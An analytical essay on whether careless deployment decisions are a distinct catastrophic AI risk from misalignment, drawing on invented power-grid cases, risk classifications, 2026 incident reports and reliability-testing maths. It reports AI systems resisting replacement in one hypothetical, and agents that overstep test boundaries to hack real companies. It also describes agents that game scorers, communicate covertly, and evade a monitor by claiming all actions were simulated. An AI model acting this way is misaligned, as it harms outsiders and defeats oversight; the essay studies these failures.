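# Bad deployment decisions as a source of catastrophic AI risk, compared with misalignment

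## What does it mean to blame the decision to deploy?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will help cause harm on the scale of mass death or the lasting loss of essential institutions. Much of the research concerns AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended, or people who use AI as a weapon. An organisation could also cause a catastrophe by giving an AI system a critical job without knowing whether the system can do it safely. Two invented cases show how this differs from the problem of unintended goals, and how both problems can overlap.

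A regional electricity operator puts an AI system in charge of opening and closing the circuits that route power around the grid. The system's only aim is the one its developers gave it, to keep the supply steady, but it is unreliable in a way the operator never looked for. The operator tests it for six weeks of mild weather and then removes the human controllers' veto. In the first ice storm, the system misreads frozen sensors, disconnects three healthy lines and pushes their load onto neighbouring lines, which burn out. Parts of the region have no power for a month.

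A second operator gives the same job to a different system after the same six weeks of trials. During training, this system acquired the goal of staying in control of whatever it is running, which its developers neither intended nor noticed. It switches circuits perfectly. A year later, the operator schedules a replacement. The system disconnects the substations that the engineers need for the changeover, and parts of this region also lose power for a month.

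A *threat model* is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and under which conditions. Most accounts of the second blackout would begin with *misalignment*, a difference between a system's goals or behavioural tendencies and those its developers or users intended. The first blackout was a *malfunction without misalignment*, in which the system had no unintended goal but failed through error, unreliability or unsuitability for the job. Both operators, however, made a *deployment decision*, a choice to give an AI system a particular job with particular access and authority, whether inside an organisation or in a product for customers. Both regions would have kept their power if the operators had left the switching to people.

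Both operators did too little *verification*. Verification means gathering evidence, through testing, analysis or monitored use, that a system is safe enough for a stated job. Six weeks of mild weather is decent evidence only about switching in mild weather. A deployment decision is *inappropriate* when the organisation lacks evidence of safety that matches what could go wrong in the stated job. The judgement therefore depends on what the organisation knew, not on how things turned out. The first operator's decision would have been just as bad if the ice storm had never come. An operator who tested through ten winters and then lost the grid to something nobody could have foreseen would have been unlucky, but the decision to deploy would not have been inappropriate.

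How much evidence is enough depends on the stakes. In a *high-stakes role*, one failure, or many copies of the same failure, could cause severe or irreversible harm. One example is controlling the switches on a power grid. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) gives another, the use of AI models in government agencies where the models can access classified information and secure networks. The evidence needed also depends on the system's *permissions*, meaning what it may do with its tools and connections. The first operator could have let the system propose switching operations and kept the power to veto them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends roughly this order: asking whether the setting is high-stakes, asking how a failure could cascade through connected systems, and then restricting what the system can do. For a few jobs, such as direct control of nuclear weapons,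 it advises refusing deployment whatever the benefits and safeguards, which in effect means that no evidence anyone could gather would be enough.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) groups threat models by the source of the harm, because the source determines which interventions could help. Two of its groups, harms from incompetence and harms from misdirected competence, closely fit the grid operators. The remedies can conflict. A more capable system might have coped with the frozen sensors, but people who worry mainly about an AI takeover may object to a proposal because it makes systems more competent.

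Not giving the AI the job would have prevented the harm in both regions. This makes the deployment decision easy to blame, perhaps too easy, since almost any harm from AI could be prevented by not using it. Blaming the decision is meaningful only if the blame is based on the missing evidence.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers who study how people work with machines were criticising careless automation long before modern AI. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished four ways of dealing with an automated system. Use is an operator's choice to switch it on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it, commonly because of false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers automate a function, and managers introduce it, "without due regard for the consequences for human performance", leaving the operator with whatever duties remain. They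 added that abuse can promote misuse and disuse. An investigator who blames only the inattentive operator may therefore miss the role of the manager who created the operator's job.

This is much the same complaint, with a different standard. Parasuraman and Riley asked how automation affects the people who work beside it, and by their definition a manager could abuse a machine that never failed. Their vocabulary has also shifted, and in AI safety "misuse" now usually means deliberately using a system to do harm.

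*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an influential early paper on the safety of machine learning, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. It listed five research problems, including reward hacking, in which a system earns its training reward in a way nobody wanted, and distributional shift, in which circumstances differ from those in training. The ice storm is a clear example of distributional shift. But all five problems are about how to build or train a better system, so they don't cover the manager's decision that this one was ready for winter.

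By 2019, writers on AI policy commonly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents (a word that some researchers reject for harms that follow from a choice). In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that this division focuses attention on the last step before the harm, although the causal chain is often much longer. Their example was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

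Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguished possible explanations by what would have to change to prevent the harm. Changing a malicious person's motives or access would prevent misuse, and making an engineer more patient, competent or cautious would prevent an accident. If the cause is structural, neither change would help much, because the same incentives would act on the next person. They therefore used the term *structural risk* for risk that arises from incentives and relations among actors rather than from one actor's malice or one system's fault.

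A deployment decision is hard to blame entirely on either the engineer or the incentives. Somebody at Uber chose to run the car with its automatic emergency braking off and could have chosen otherwise, but another person under the same pressure might well have done the same. Both statements can be true of one crash, since Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a perspective to add to accidents and misuse. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) extends this with a framework in which structural forces influence both misuse and system failures.

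*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the risk into malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs, the last being systems that people can no longer control. Careless deployment can fall under AI race or organizational risks, depending on why the organisation was careless. The AI race category covers competitive pressures that could drive people to deploy AI in unsafe ways, though this is in nobody's interest. Organizational risks include accidents that can happen without such pressure. The paper illustrates these with disasters in which competition was weak, such as the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when the space race had largely died down, and the Chernobyl nuclear accident in the same year.

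According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), organisations that build AI may drift toward failure without negligence or malice, even while completing every safety process they have. The first grid operator removed the veto on a particular day, but a more typical company might drift by widening a system's permissions a little each month, and nobody there would remember having decided anything. Each widening is still a deployment decision because it gives the system new authority, but an investigator would have trouble identifying which one to blame.

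### Where the classifications put it

Authors who agree that hasty deployment is dangerous classify the danger differently. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, put a story about a false alarm that starts a war in the AI race category. In the story, military leaders hand retaliation over to AI systems because they fear a surprise attack. They know that a malfunction could escalate and would prefer that every country automated less, but they do not trust their adversaries to hold back. One system then mistakenly detects an attack and retaliates, and the other side's systems retaliate in turn.

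*Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin, 2024), a report written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, describes a similar case in which a Russian AI monitoring system malfunctions during a military exercise and sets off a false alarm, and NATO strikes first. Martin counts this as misuse, using a broad definition that covers catastrophes caused mainly by human decisions. The organisation's own summary, *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024), explicitly includes reckless deployment without adequate safeguards.

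Martin concedes that no sharp line separates accidents from misuse, since almost nobody wants an existential catastrophe and bad decisions play some part in all of them. The report still draws one, excluding takeover by misaligned systems and the pressures that lead a team to cut corners or race toward dangerous artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly, AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work). In one of its scenarios, companies rush unreliable AI into medicine, social work and diplomacy, which counts as misuse. If the same companies had rushed out a misaligned system that seized control, the catastrophe would fall outside the report, even if they had been just as hasty.

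Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) groups risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It has no separate category for hasty deployment, and most of its discussion of unwise deployment comes under mistakes. It defines a mistake as a harm that the system causes without knowing that its outputs would have consequences the developer did not intend. In the paper's example, which is close to the case of the first grid operator, an AI agent running a power grid is unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage.

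Shah and colleagues name the complexity of the real world as the main driver of mistakes. The role of the organisation that put the agent in charge of the grid appears mostly in their remedies, which are to keep AI out of extreme-stakes situations, check its actions with a "shield" before they take effect, and deploy in stages. The decision to deploy looks like a cause only in their remarks on military applications, where competitive pressure could lead to deployment despite the risks. The harm may instead belong under structural risks if changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented it. They warn that their risk areas overlap and do not cover everything.

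Their account of misalignment also includes deployment decisions. In one scenario, a coding system learns to get its changes accepted rather than to write good code. As its developers grow confident in it, they give it more permissions and less oversight, which lets it insert a vulnerability that later allows it to deploy code unsupervised.

Shah and colleagues give what may be the best reason for treating bad deployment decisions separately. They argue that misalignment is a property of the system, so examining the model is enough to assess it, at least for specific inputs. Assessing mistakes, misuse and structural risks requires looking at the setting in which the system works. An inspector could examine the first grid system completely, find no unintended goal, and still not know whether it should be deployed on a grid.

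Other classifications leave less room for blaming the decision to deploy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides causes by who or what bears primary responsibility: people who intend harm, AI systems that pursue unintended goals, or complex interactions that no single actor intended. A manager who means well but deploys a system without checking it does not fit easily into any of these categories. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) covers only the two dangers in its title, which suits a paper about the possibility that aligning AI makes it more useful to people who want to do harm. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) treats hasty deployment into military command, logistics and intelligence as a step within the misalignment threat model, because the system might be misaligned and use its position to gain control. According to ASIS International, an association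 of security professionals, the International AI Safety Report 2026 classes fabricated information, flawed code and loss of control together as malfunctions.

Applied to the two grid operators, the definitions give these results:

| Classification | Unreliable system in the ice storm | System with a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race if rivals put the operator under pressure, organizational risks if not | Rogue AIs |
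| Martin | Misuse | Outside misuse |
| Shah and colleagues | Mistakes | Misalignment |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | No clear place | Misalignment |
| International AI Safety Report 2026, by ASIS International's account | Malfunctions | Malfunctions |

The right-hand column omits the second operator's haste, even though both operators ran the same inadequate trial. Once a system turns out to have a hidden goal, the usual label describes the system and not the people who gave it control of the switches.

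This leaves two questions. The first is whether bad deployment decisions are a distinct threat. They are if they can lead to catastrophe without misalignment, and if preventing them takes something other than aligning the system. They are much less distinct if, in practice, a careless decision could lead to catastrophe only when the system is misaligned, because haste would then be just one of the conditions under which misalignment causes harm. The second question is how much of the total risk these decisions account for. Any answer will depend on how one counts the second grid operator, whose region would have kept its power if either the system had had no hidden goal or the operator had left people in control of the switches.

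## How can a bad deployment decision be told apart from a misaligned system?

Lawyers commonly use a *but-for test*, under which a factor caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. When an AI system does damage, an investigator can apply the test twice. The alignment question is whether the harm would have happened if the system's tendencies had been as intended. The verification question is whether it would have happened if the organisation had verified the system to a reasonable standard and set reasonable limits on it, such as narrow permissions, monitoring and a dependable way for people to stop it.

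If the answer to either question is no, the factor in that question was a cause. The answers can combine in four ways, shown here with the grid operators and two more cautious colleagues.

| Would it have happened with the intended tendencies? | Would it have happened with reasonable verification and limits? | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Bad deployment decision | The first operator never tries its unreliable system in winter, and the system fails in an ice storm |
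| No | Yes | Misalignment | An operator runs long trials, pays outsiders to look for hidden goals and keeps a manual override. The system has a hidden goal anyway and gets past the override through a flaw nobody knew about |
| No | No | Both | The second operator's system has a hidden goal, and the operator has given up its veto |
| Yes | Yes | Neither | An operator tests through ten winters, then loses the grid to something nobody could have foreseen |

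Without the word "reasonable", the verification question would be trivial, because not using the AI at all would prevent almost any harm. "Reasonable" here means what a careful organisation could have done with the knowledge available at the time, given how bad a failure could be. People will disagree about where that standard lies, and some of the verdicts below depend on it.

The but-for test is known to fail when two faults are each enough to cause the harm. Suppose a system has a hidden goal that no reasonable inspection would find, and also misreads frozen sensors, a fault that a winter trial would have revealed. If each fault would have caused a blackout on the same night, fixing only one would not have prevented it. Both answers are then yes, even though the blackout was not simply bad luck. An investigator who gets two yeses should check what would have happened with both faults fixed.

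### Anthropic changes its explanation

The two questions can be tried on several AI incidents from 2026, all of which happened while organisations were testing how well AI models can hack. These tests still involved deployment decisions, because somebody gave a model the job of attacking a target and particular access to do it with.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. The models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but the test environment, which an outside partner had built, was misconfigured and left the internet open.

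Claude Opus 4.7 took user data from a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software to the public, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model then used what it collected from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third company's systems and stopped after identifying the company as real.

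Anthropic's July report called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a model during a test). The models mistook real systems for parts of the exercise, which Anthropic thought was arguably reasonable given what it had told them. On that view, a model with exactly the intended tendencies might have made the same mistake. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped.

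A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems. In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment, which added a fourth incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It called the two problems biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, meaning that they were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic withdrew its July claim about what the models had believed, because the claim had relied on the models' own accounts.

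The September assessment nevertheless held that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. Anthropic therefore answered no to the verification question throughout. That is also the easier answer to accept, because isolation was plainly a reasonable standard. Anthropic had meant to meet it and had told the models that it was in place. In its August post, Anthropic conceded that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and had no process for checking that the environment was sealed.

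### Re-running the model with different evidence

The alignment question is harder because a bad action does not by itself show that a system is misaligned. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. In the Anthropic cases, the explanation was an honest mistake about what was real.

Anthropic tested whether its models had acted harmfully because they mistakenly believed the systems they had reached weren't real. The researchers cut a transcript off shortly before a harmful action and edited the evidence the model could see, for example by adding signs that the systems were real. They then let the model continue from there many times, and an AI grader counted how often it still took the action. If the mistaken belief caused the harm, evidence that the systems were real should make the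 action much rarer.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead in about 45% of runs however strong the evidence was. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original transcript, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way about 1% of the time.

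Opus 4.7 had a different problem. In its written reasoning, it correctly identified the company as real, and adding a record of the company's long history barely changed how often it continued, from about 69% of runs to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and in nearly all of those runs the model did nothing beyond reading. A firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The model had treated being able to reach a system as permission to attack it, which Anthropic could have prevented with a sentence about which systems were in scope. However, a model with the intended tendencies should have considered whether it had permission before deleting a stranger's user account, and Opus 4.7 raised that question in only 1.5% of re-runs.

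The re-runs also removed the reassurance Anthropic had taken from the research model in July. When the researchers restarted it from the point where it had originally stopped, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It readily gave up the task, though, when new instructions offered a penalty-free way to end a broken exercise. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to end its exercise after accidentally breaking its own target, but the command for abandoning the task did not work because of another misconfiguration. It tried seven more times during the run. Anthropic is less worried about this case than about the other three, and it does look like the one caused mainly by the organisation's failure.

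These experiments have limits. The edits and simulated responses could not perfectly reproduce the original environment, and a model restarted halfway through an attack may continue partly because it has already begun. Anthropic found signs of this effect. A reminder of the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

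More fundamentally, editing the evidence changes a model's information but not its tendencies. This can rule out an honest mistake, but the alignment question is whether a system with different tendencies would have acted differently in the same situation. Testing other models in that situation comes closer to answering it. Anthropic built simulated versions of the faulty exercise and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

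The gap suggests that the models' tendencies made a large difference, since all three faced the same kind of misconfigured task. The absolute rates are less informative because the AI program running the simulations was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, and whenever a model did severe harm, it had correctly described at least part of the scene as fake. There was also no perfectly aligned model to compare with, and the newer models were not better everywhere. Opus 5 never went ahead when Anthropic placed it at the point where Mythos 5 had committed itself, but it nearly always did at the corresponding point in the research model's transcript.

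The best reading of the Mythos 5 incident is that the deployment decision and the misalignment were both causes. An isolated environment would have prevented the harm, and so, very probably, would a model that took signs of reality seriously. The two can also interact, since the misalignment would have weakened a monitoring system that Anthropic used elsewhere. When Anthropic checked whether that system would have caught the incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written claims that everything was simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

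### OpenAI and the AI Security Institute

Anthropic had begun searching its records because of a larger incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately and offline got around their isolation, shared discoveries with one another, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

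OpenAI blames the models for cheating to obtain rewards, persisting at tasks that looked impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from one another. It also blames its own safeguards, because it had not extended the protections in its products to this evaluation. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves came from that group.

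Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, a researcher from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt's summary in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised channel. They had a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it.

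Some of the agents were fairly clearly misaligned. They wrote that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised and carried on, while others called it unethical and refused. As far as OpenAI's account shows, nobody had told any of them that the outside world was simulated, so this was not the kind of honest mistake that Anthropic first proposed.

The verification question is harder to answer here than it was for Anthropic, where access had simply been open. OpenAI had tested its barriers, and the agents got through them using flaws unknown at the time. If isolation were the only standard, OpenAI would resemble the careful operator in the table, whose system defeats a sound override. But OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning and had not run them on this evaluation. By its own estimate, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before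 the breach. One of its teams had also noticed agents reaching the internet in late May, and, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. The answer is probably no here too, assuming the security team would have used the extra day well.

One of OpenAI's later experiments makes the questions harder to separate. It found that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. An organisation had changed the model's setup without changing the model itself. Whether this counts as better tendencies or better limits depends on whether "the system" means the trained model alone or also includes everything a company puts around it. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*,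 a critical review of the company's account, argues that OpenAI is wrong to treat its problem as mostly prosaic. A hundredfold improvement from ordinary product settings is some evidence for OpenAI's view, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do in untested settings.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent used deception to try to get harmful code accepted into a public software project. A human maintainer rejected it, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

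AISI deliberately left the internet on and switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full capabilities, so this is the clearest deployment decision of the three. The institute had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own admission, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise in real time. Tighter network controls would have prevented the actions, but AISI notes that its settings were common practice among evaluators. This seems to show that the whole field's standard had fallen behind the models, rather than that AISI's settings were reasonable. AISI now says roughly the same about its own standard.

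The runs also allow a comparison between models, which Anthropic's original incidents did not. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Differences this large under the same permissions suggest that the models' tendencies mattered, though weaker models may have lacked the ability to take such actions. The Mythos 5 runs were also not independent, because later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, faulty instructions had made the task look unsolvable. AISI doubts that this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way with correct instructions.

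In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) used ideas from criminology to compare all three groups of incidents. They rated confidence that an AI agent had performed the actions separately from confidence that the stated reason was right. All three groups scored high on who acted and medium on why. Between July and September, Anthropic's explanation changed while its account of who had acted stayed the same. In the OpenAI case, the parties still disagree about the agents' purpose. Hugging Face's investigators concluded that the agents were after the test's solutions, while METR emphasised curiosity about the scoring system. OpenAI reported that most agents already had the answer but thought the scorer would also check their method.

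Such doubts affect the alignment question far more than the verification question. Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore assign duties of prevention according to what each party controls. A developer controls a model's training and monitoring, a testing partner controls the environment, and a platform controls what strangers can do on it. The AI system controls none of these, so it gets no duty. They treat these duties as separate from blame and legal liability. Their cases include only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, so they can't be used to estimate how common such incidents are. A testing partner can still seal a test environment before anyone has explained why the model acted as it did.

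### The trouble with "accident"

In *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, Nolan (2026) quoted the security researcher Charlie Eriksen asking who is ultimately responsible when an autonomous agent acts outside its boundaries. The usual vocabulary makes this question harder to answer. The AI researcher David Krueger had complained about that vocabulary on the forum LessWrong three years earlier.

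Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, expected reckless and negligent deployment to be the default for any technology that can seriously harm outsiders, unless regulation prevents it. Calling this an "accident" wrongly suggests that the harm was unpredictable, when it was an obvious risk that people failed to take seriously, and calling it "misuse" wrongly suggests that someone wanted the harm. Krueger wrote that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

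Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people do blame companies for accidents involving their products, as they blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas calling a problem "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that the word "accident" would lead people to think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful.

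Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, pointed out that President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. He also wanted to keep some way of distinguishing an AI that kills everyone against its makers' wishes from one that does so because they wanted it to, since newcomers tend to assume that any talk of catastrophe means the second. Rob Bensinger objected to the proposed substitute, "recklessness", because researchers who did not feel reckless would conclude that the warning was for somebody else. He also thought the word would draw attention to developers' psychology and away from the properties of the AI. His complaint about "accident" was that it sounds minor.

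Much of this disagreement is about connotations, as the participants partly recognized. Byrnes eventually agreed that accident versus misuse is a poor way to divide catastrophic risks, but still saw a fairly solid difference between an AI that does what its designers intended and one that does what they never wanted. Krueger thought even this distinction was less solid than it looks, because people's intentions are incomplete. For example, the generals on both sides of a war may get exactly the AI they asked for, and everyone may die even though neither side intended it. Deciding whether a system is misaligned raises the same problem, since it requires somebody to have intended something definite.

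Krueger's post also includes a slide on legal notions of culpability, which are more useful than a choice between two words. In simplified form, an accident is a harm that the person could not have been expected to foresee. Negligence means that the person should have known of the risk, and recklessness means that the person knew of it and went ahead. The two most culpable levels are oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect of what the person wants, and intent, where the harm is the aim. The first grid operator, who never thought about winter, was negligent. If an engineer had warned the managers about frozen sensors before they removed the veto, the managers would have been reckless, but the blackout and both but-for answers would have been the same.

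The scale therefore adds something that the two questions leave out, namely how culpable the organisation was. Read loosely, and not as a legal finding, it also separates the incidents of 2026. Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew that the internet connection was open, so the worst charge that fits their account is negligence. AISI knew that access was open but did not anticipate what the agents would do with it. At OpenAI, one team had seen trouble in May, while the leaders who handled the July response did not grasp its significance, so the verdict depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. (Anthropic's word "recklessness" is a different use of the term, for a behavioural tendency in a model.)

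### Misaligned systems that look fit to deploy

A more serious objection is that the two cannot be separated. A misaligned system usually does harm only after someone deploys it, so a catastrophe from misalignment would also be a deployment failure. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes this link in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). One premise of his argument is that it will be much harder to build advanced systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but are still at least superficially attractive to deploy. On this view, misalignment becomes dangerous largely because people have reasons to deploy misaligned systems.

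The premise does show that the two causes will often occur together, but they are still distinct. In the first grid operator example, the system had no unintended goal and the region still lost power. A bad deployment decision can therefore cause harm without misalignment, whereas misalignment normally can't do much harm until someone decides to deploy the system.

A model can misbehave before it is deployed. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission in May, during training, before anyone had given the model a job outside its own development. An organisation's decisions can also contribute to misalignment. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises meant to teach it to respect boundaries, such as accepting that a task is impossible. There was weak evidence that these exercises made the model lazy. Employees found the version without them more usable,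 and the company released that one. It now calls the omission a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. Better isolation of the test environment would not have corrected this choice, because it was about how to train the model and which version to release.

The rest of the objection depends on how easily someone could have discovered that the system was unsafe. If it looked safe only because nobody examined it properly, reasonable verification would have stopped it, and the deployment decision and the misalignment are both causes. If it would have looked safe to any careful examiner and got past any reasonable limits, misalignment alone is the cause. Carlsmith's premise covers both cases.

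The second case may be very rare in high-stakes roles, though, because higher stakes require stronger evidence, and any evidence about a system clever enough to look safe to every examiner is weak. Whether an examination could rule out a hidden goal depends on how much testing can show. If none could, ten winters of perfect switching would not justify giving a system sole control of the grid, and the operator in the table who ran long trials and hired outside inspectors would still have been wrong to rely on a single override.

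## How much can testing show before a system is put to work?

Testing can support a limited claim about a complex system, such as that it fails less than once in 10,000 decisions in mild weather, with a stated level of confidence. It can't prove that the system will never fail, so every deployed system is unverified to some degree.

Careful organisations also deploy systems they have not fully verified. *Design for Validation*, by Johnson and Butler, recounts that British regulators accepted the Airbus A320, an airliner that depends on software to fly, while admitting that they could not fully verify that software. The important question is how much a given amount of testing shows, and it has an exact answer for the simplest kind of test.

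### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time it makes a decision, and that failures are independent of one another. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p needs enough trials that a system failing at that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

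(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, when p is small, the denominator is about −p, so the tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure. The table applies this formula to a system that makes 1,000 decisions a day, both in testing and in deployment.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time needed for testing | Expected failures at that rate |
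|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 30 days | One every 10 days, or about 37 a year |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3,000,000 | 8.2 years | One every 2.7 years |

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails at a rate below p per task, a test needs about 3/p tasks without a failure, or about 4.7/p tasks if one failure occurs. At the system's working pace, a test with no failures therefore has to last about three times the average gap between failures at rate p. If an organisation runs 1,000 copies of the system and each does 1,000 tasks a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000,000 means about one failure a day across all the copies.

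If the first grid operator's system made 1,000 switching decisions a day, six weeks without a failure would show that it fails less than about once in 14,000 decisions. The system could still make about 26 bad decisions a year, and the estimate applies only to mild weather.

If the system fails because of rare conditions, thousands of decisions made under ordinary conditions provide almost no evidence of its reliability. The operator should count each winter or ice storm as a trial, rather than each decision. Even after ten winters without a failure, the operator could not rule out, with 95% confidence, that the system would fail in about one winter in four.

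### Aircraft, reactors and cars

Systems that must almost never fail would take impractically long to test. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered jobs such as controlling aircraft and nuclear reactors or arming nuclear warheads. Engineers had traditionally required a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours. If the probability is one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, testing a single copy would take about 1.1 million years on average to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

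Testing would still take too long if faults were fixed as they appeared. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier debugging experiment and estimated that one program would need 23 faults removed to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last of them would take 340,000 years.

They did find an exception. If a system receives only one input a day, and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to about 1.3 years. This may help with AI systems that make slow, occasional decisions, since a simulator could present years of them in a week, but slow systems usually take longer to run, and somebody has to determine whether each answer was right. Looking back on the problem in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubt was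 now whether the simulator and the method of marking answers could be trusted.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an observer who has no prior opinion about a piece of software and watches it run for t hours without failure. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failure is t/(t + s), so it has only an even chance of lasting another t hours. To get even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure.

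An observer who has good reasons for confidence before testing can reach a stronger conclusion, but those reasons also need evidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded in all of its n previous uses. For an observer who knows nothing else about the method, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes leave a 1 in 12 chance of failure on the next use. An AI developer whose first ten models were safe could make a similar argument for the eleventh, but the calculation would overstate the case for safety because it assumes that the new model is like the old ones.

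Extremely reliable systems can still exist. Littlewood and Strigini noted that American telephone switches had reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But it is hard to know beforehand which systems are that reliable. Some jobs also demand much less reliability. Human surgeons make mistakes often enough that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients.

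Driverless cars fall in between, because they have to match the record of human drivers, which is a lower standard than aviation's but still hard to test. In the United States, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), used this rate to calculate that cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3/p again, to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are far more common, so a few million miles could be enough to learn something useful about them.

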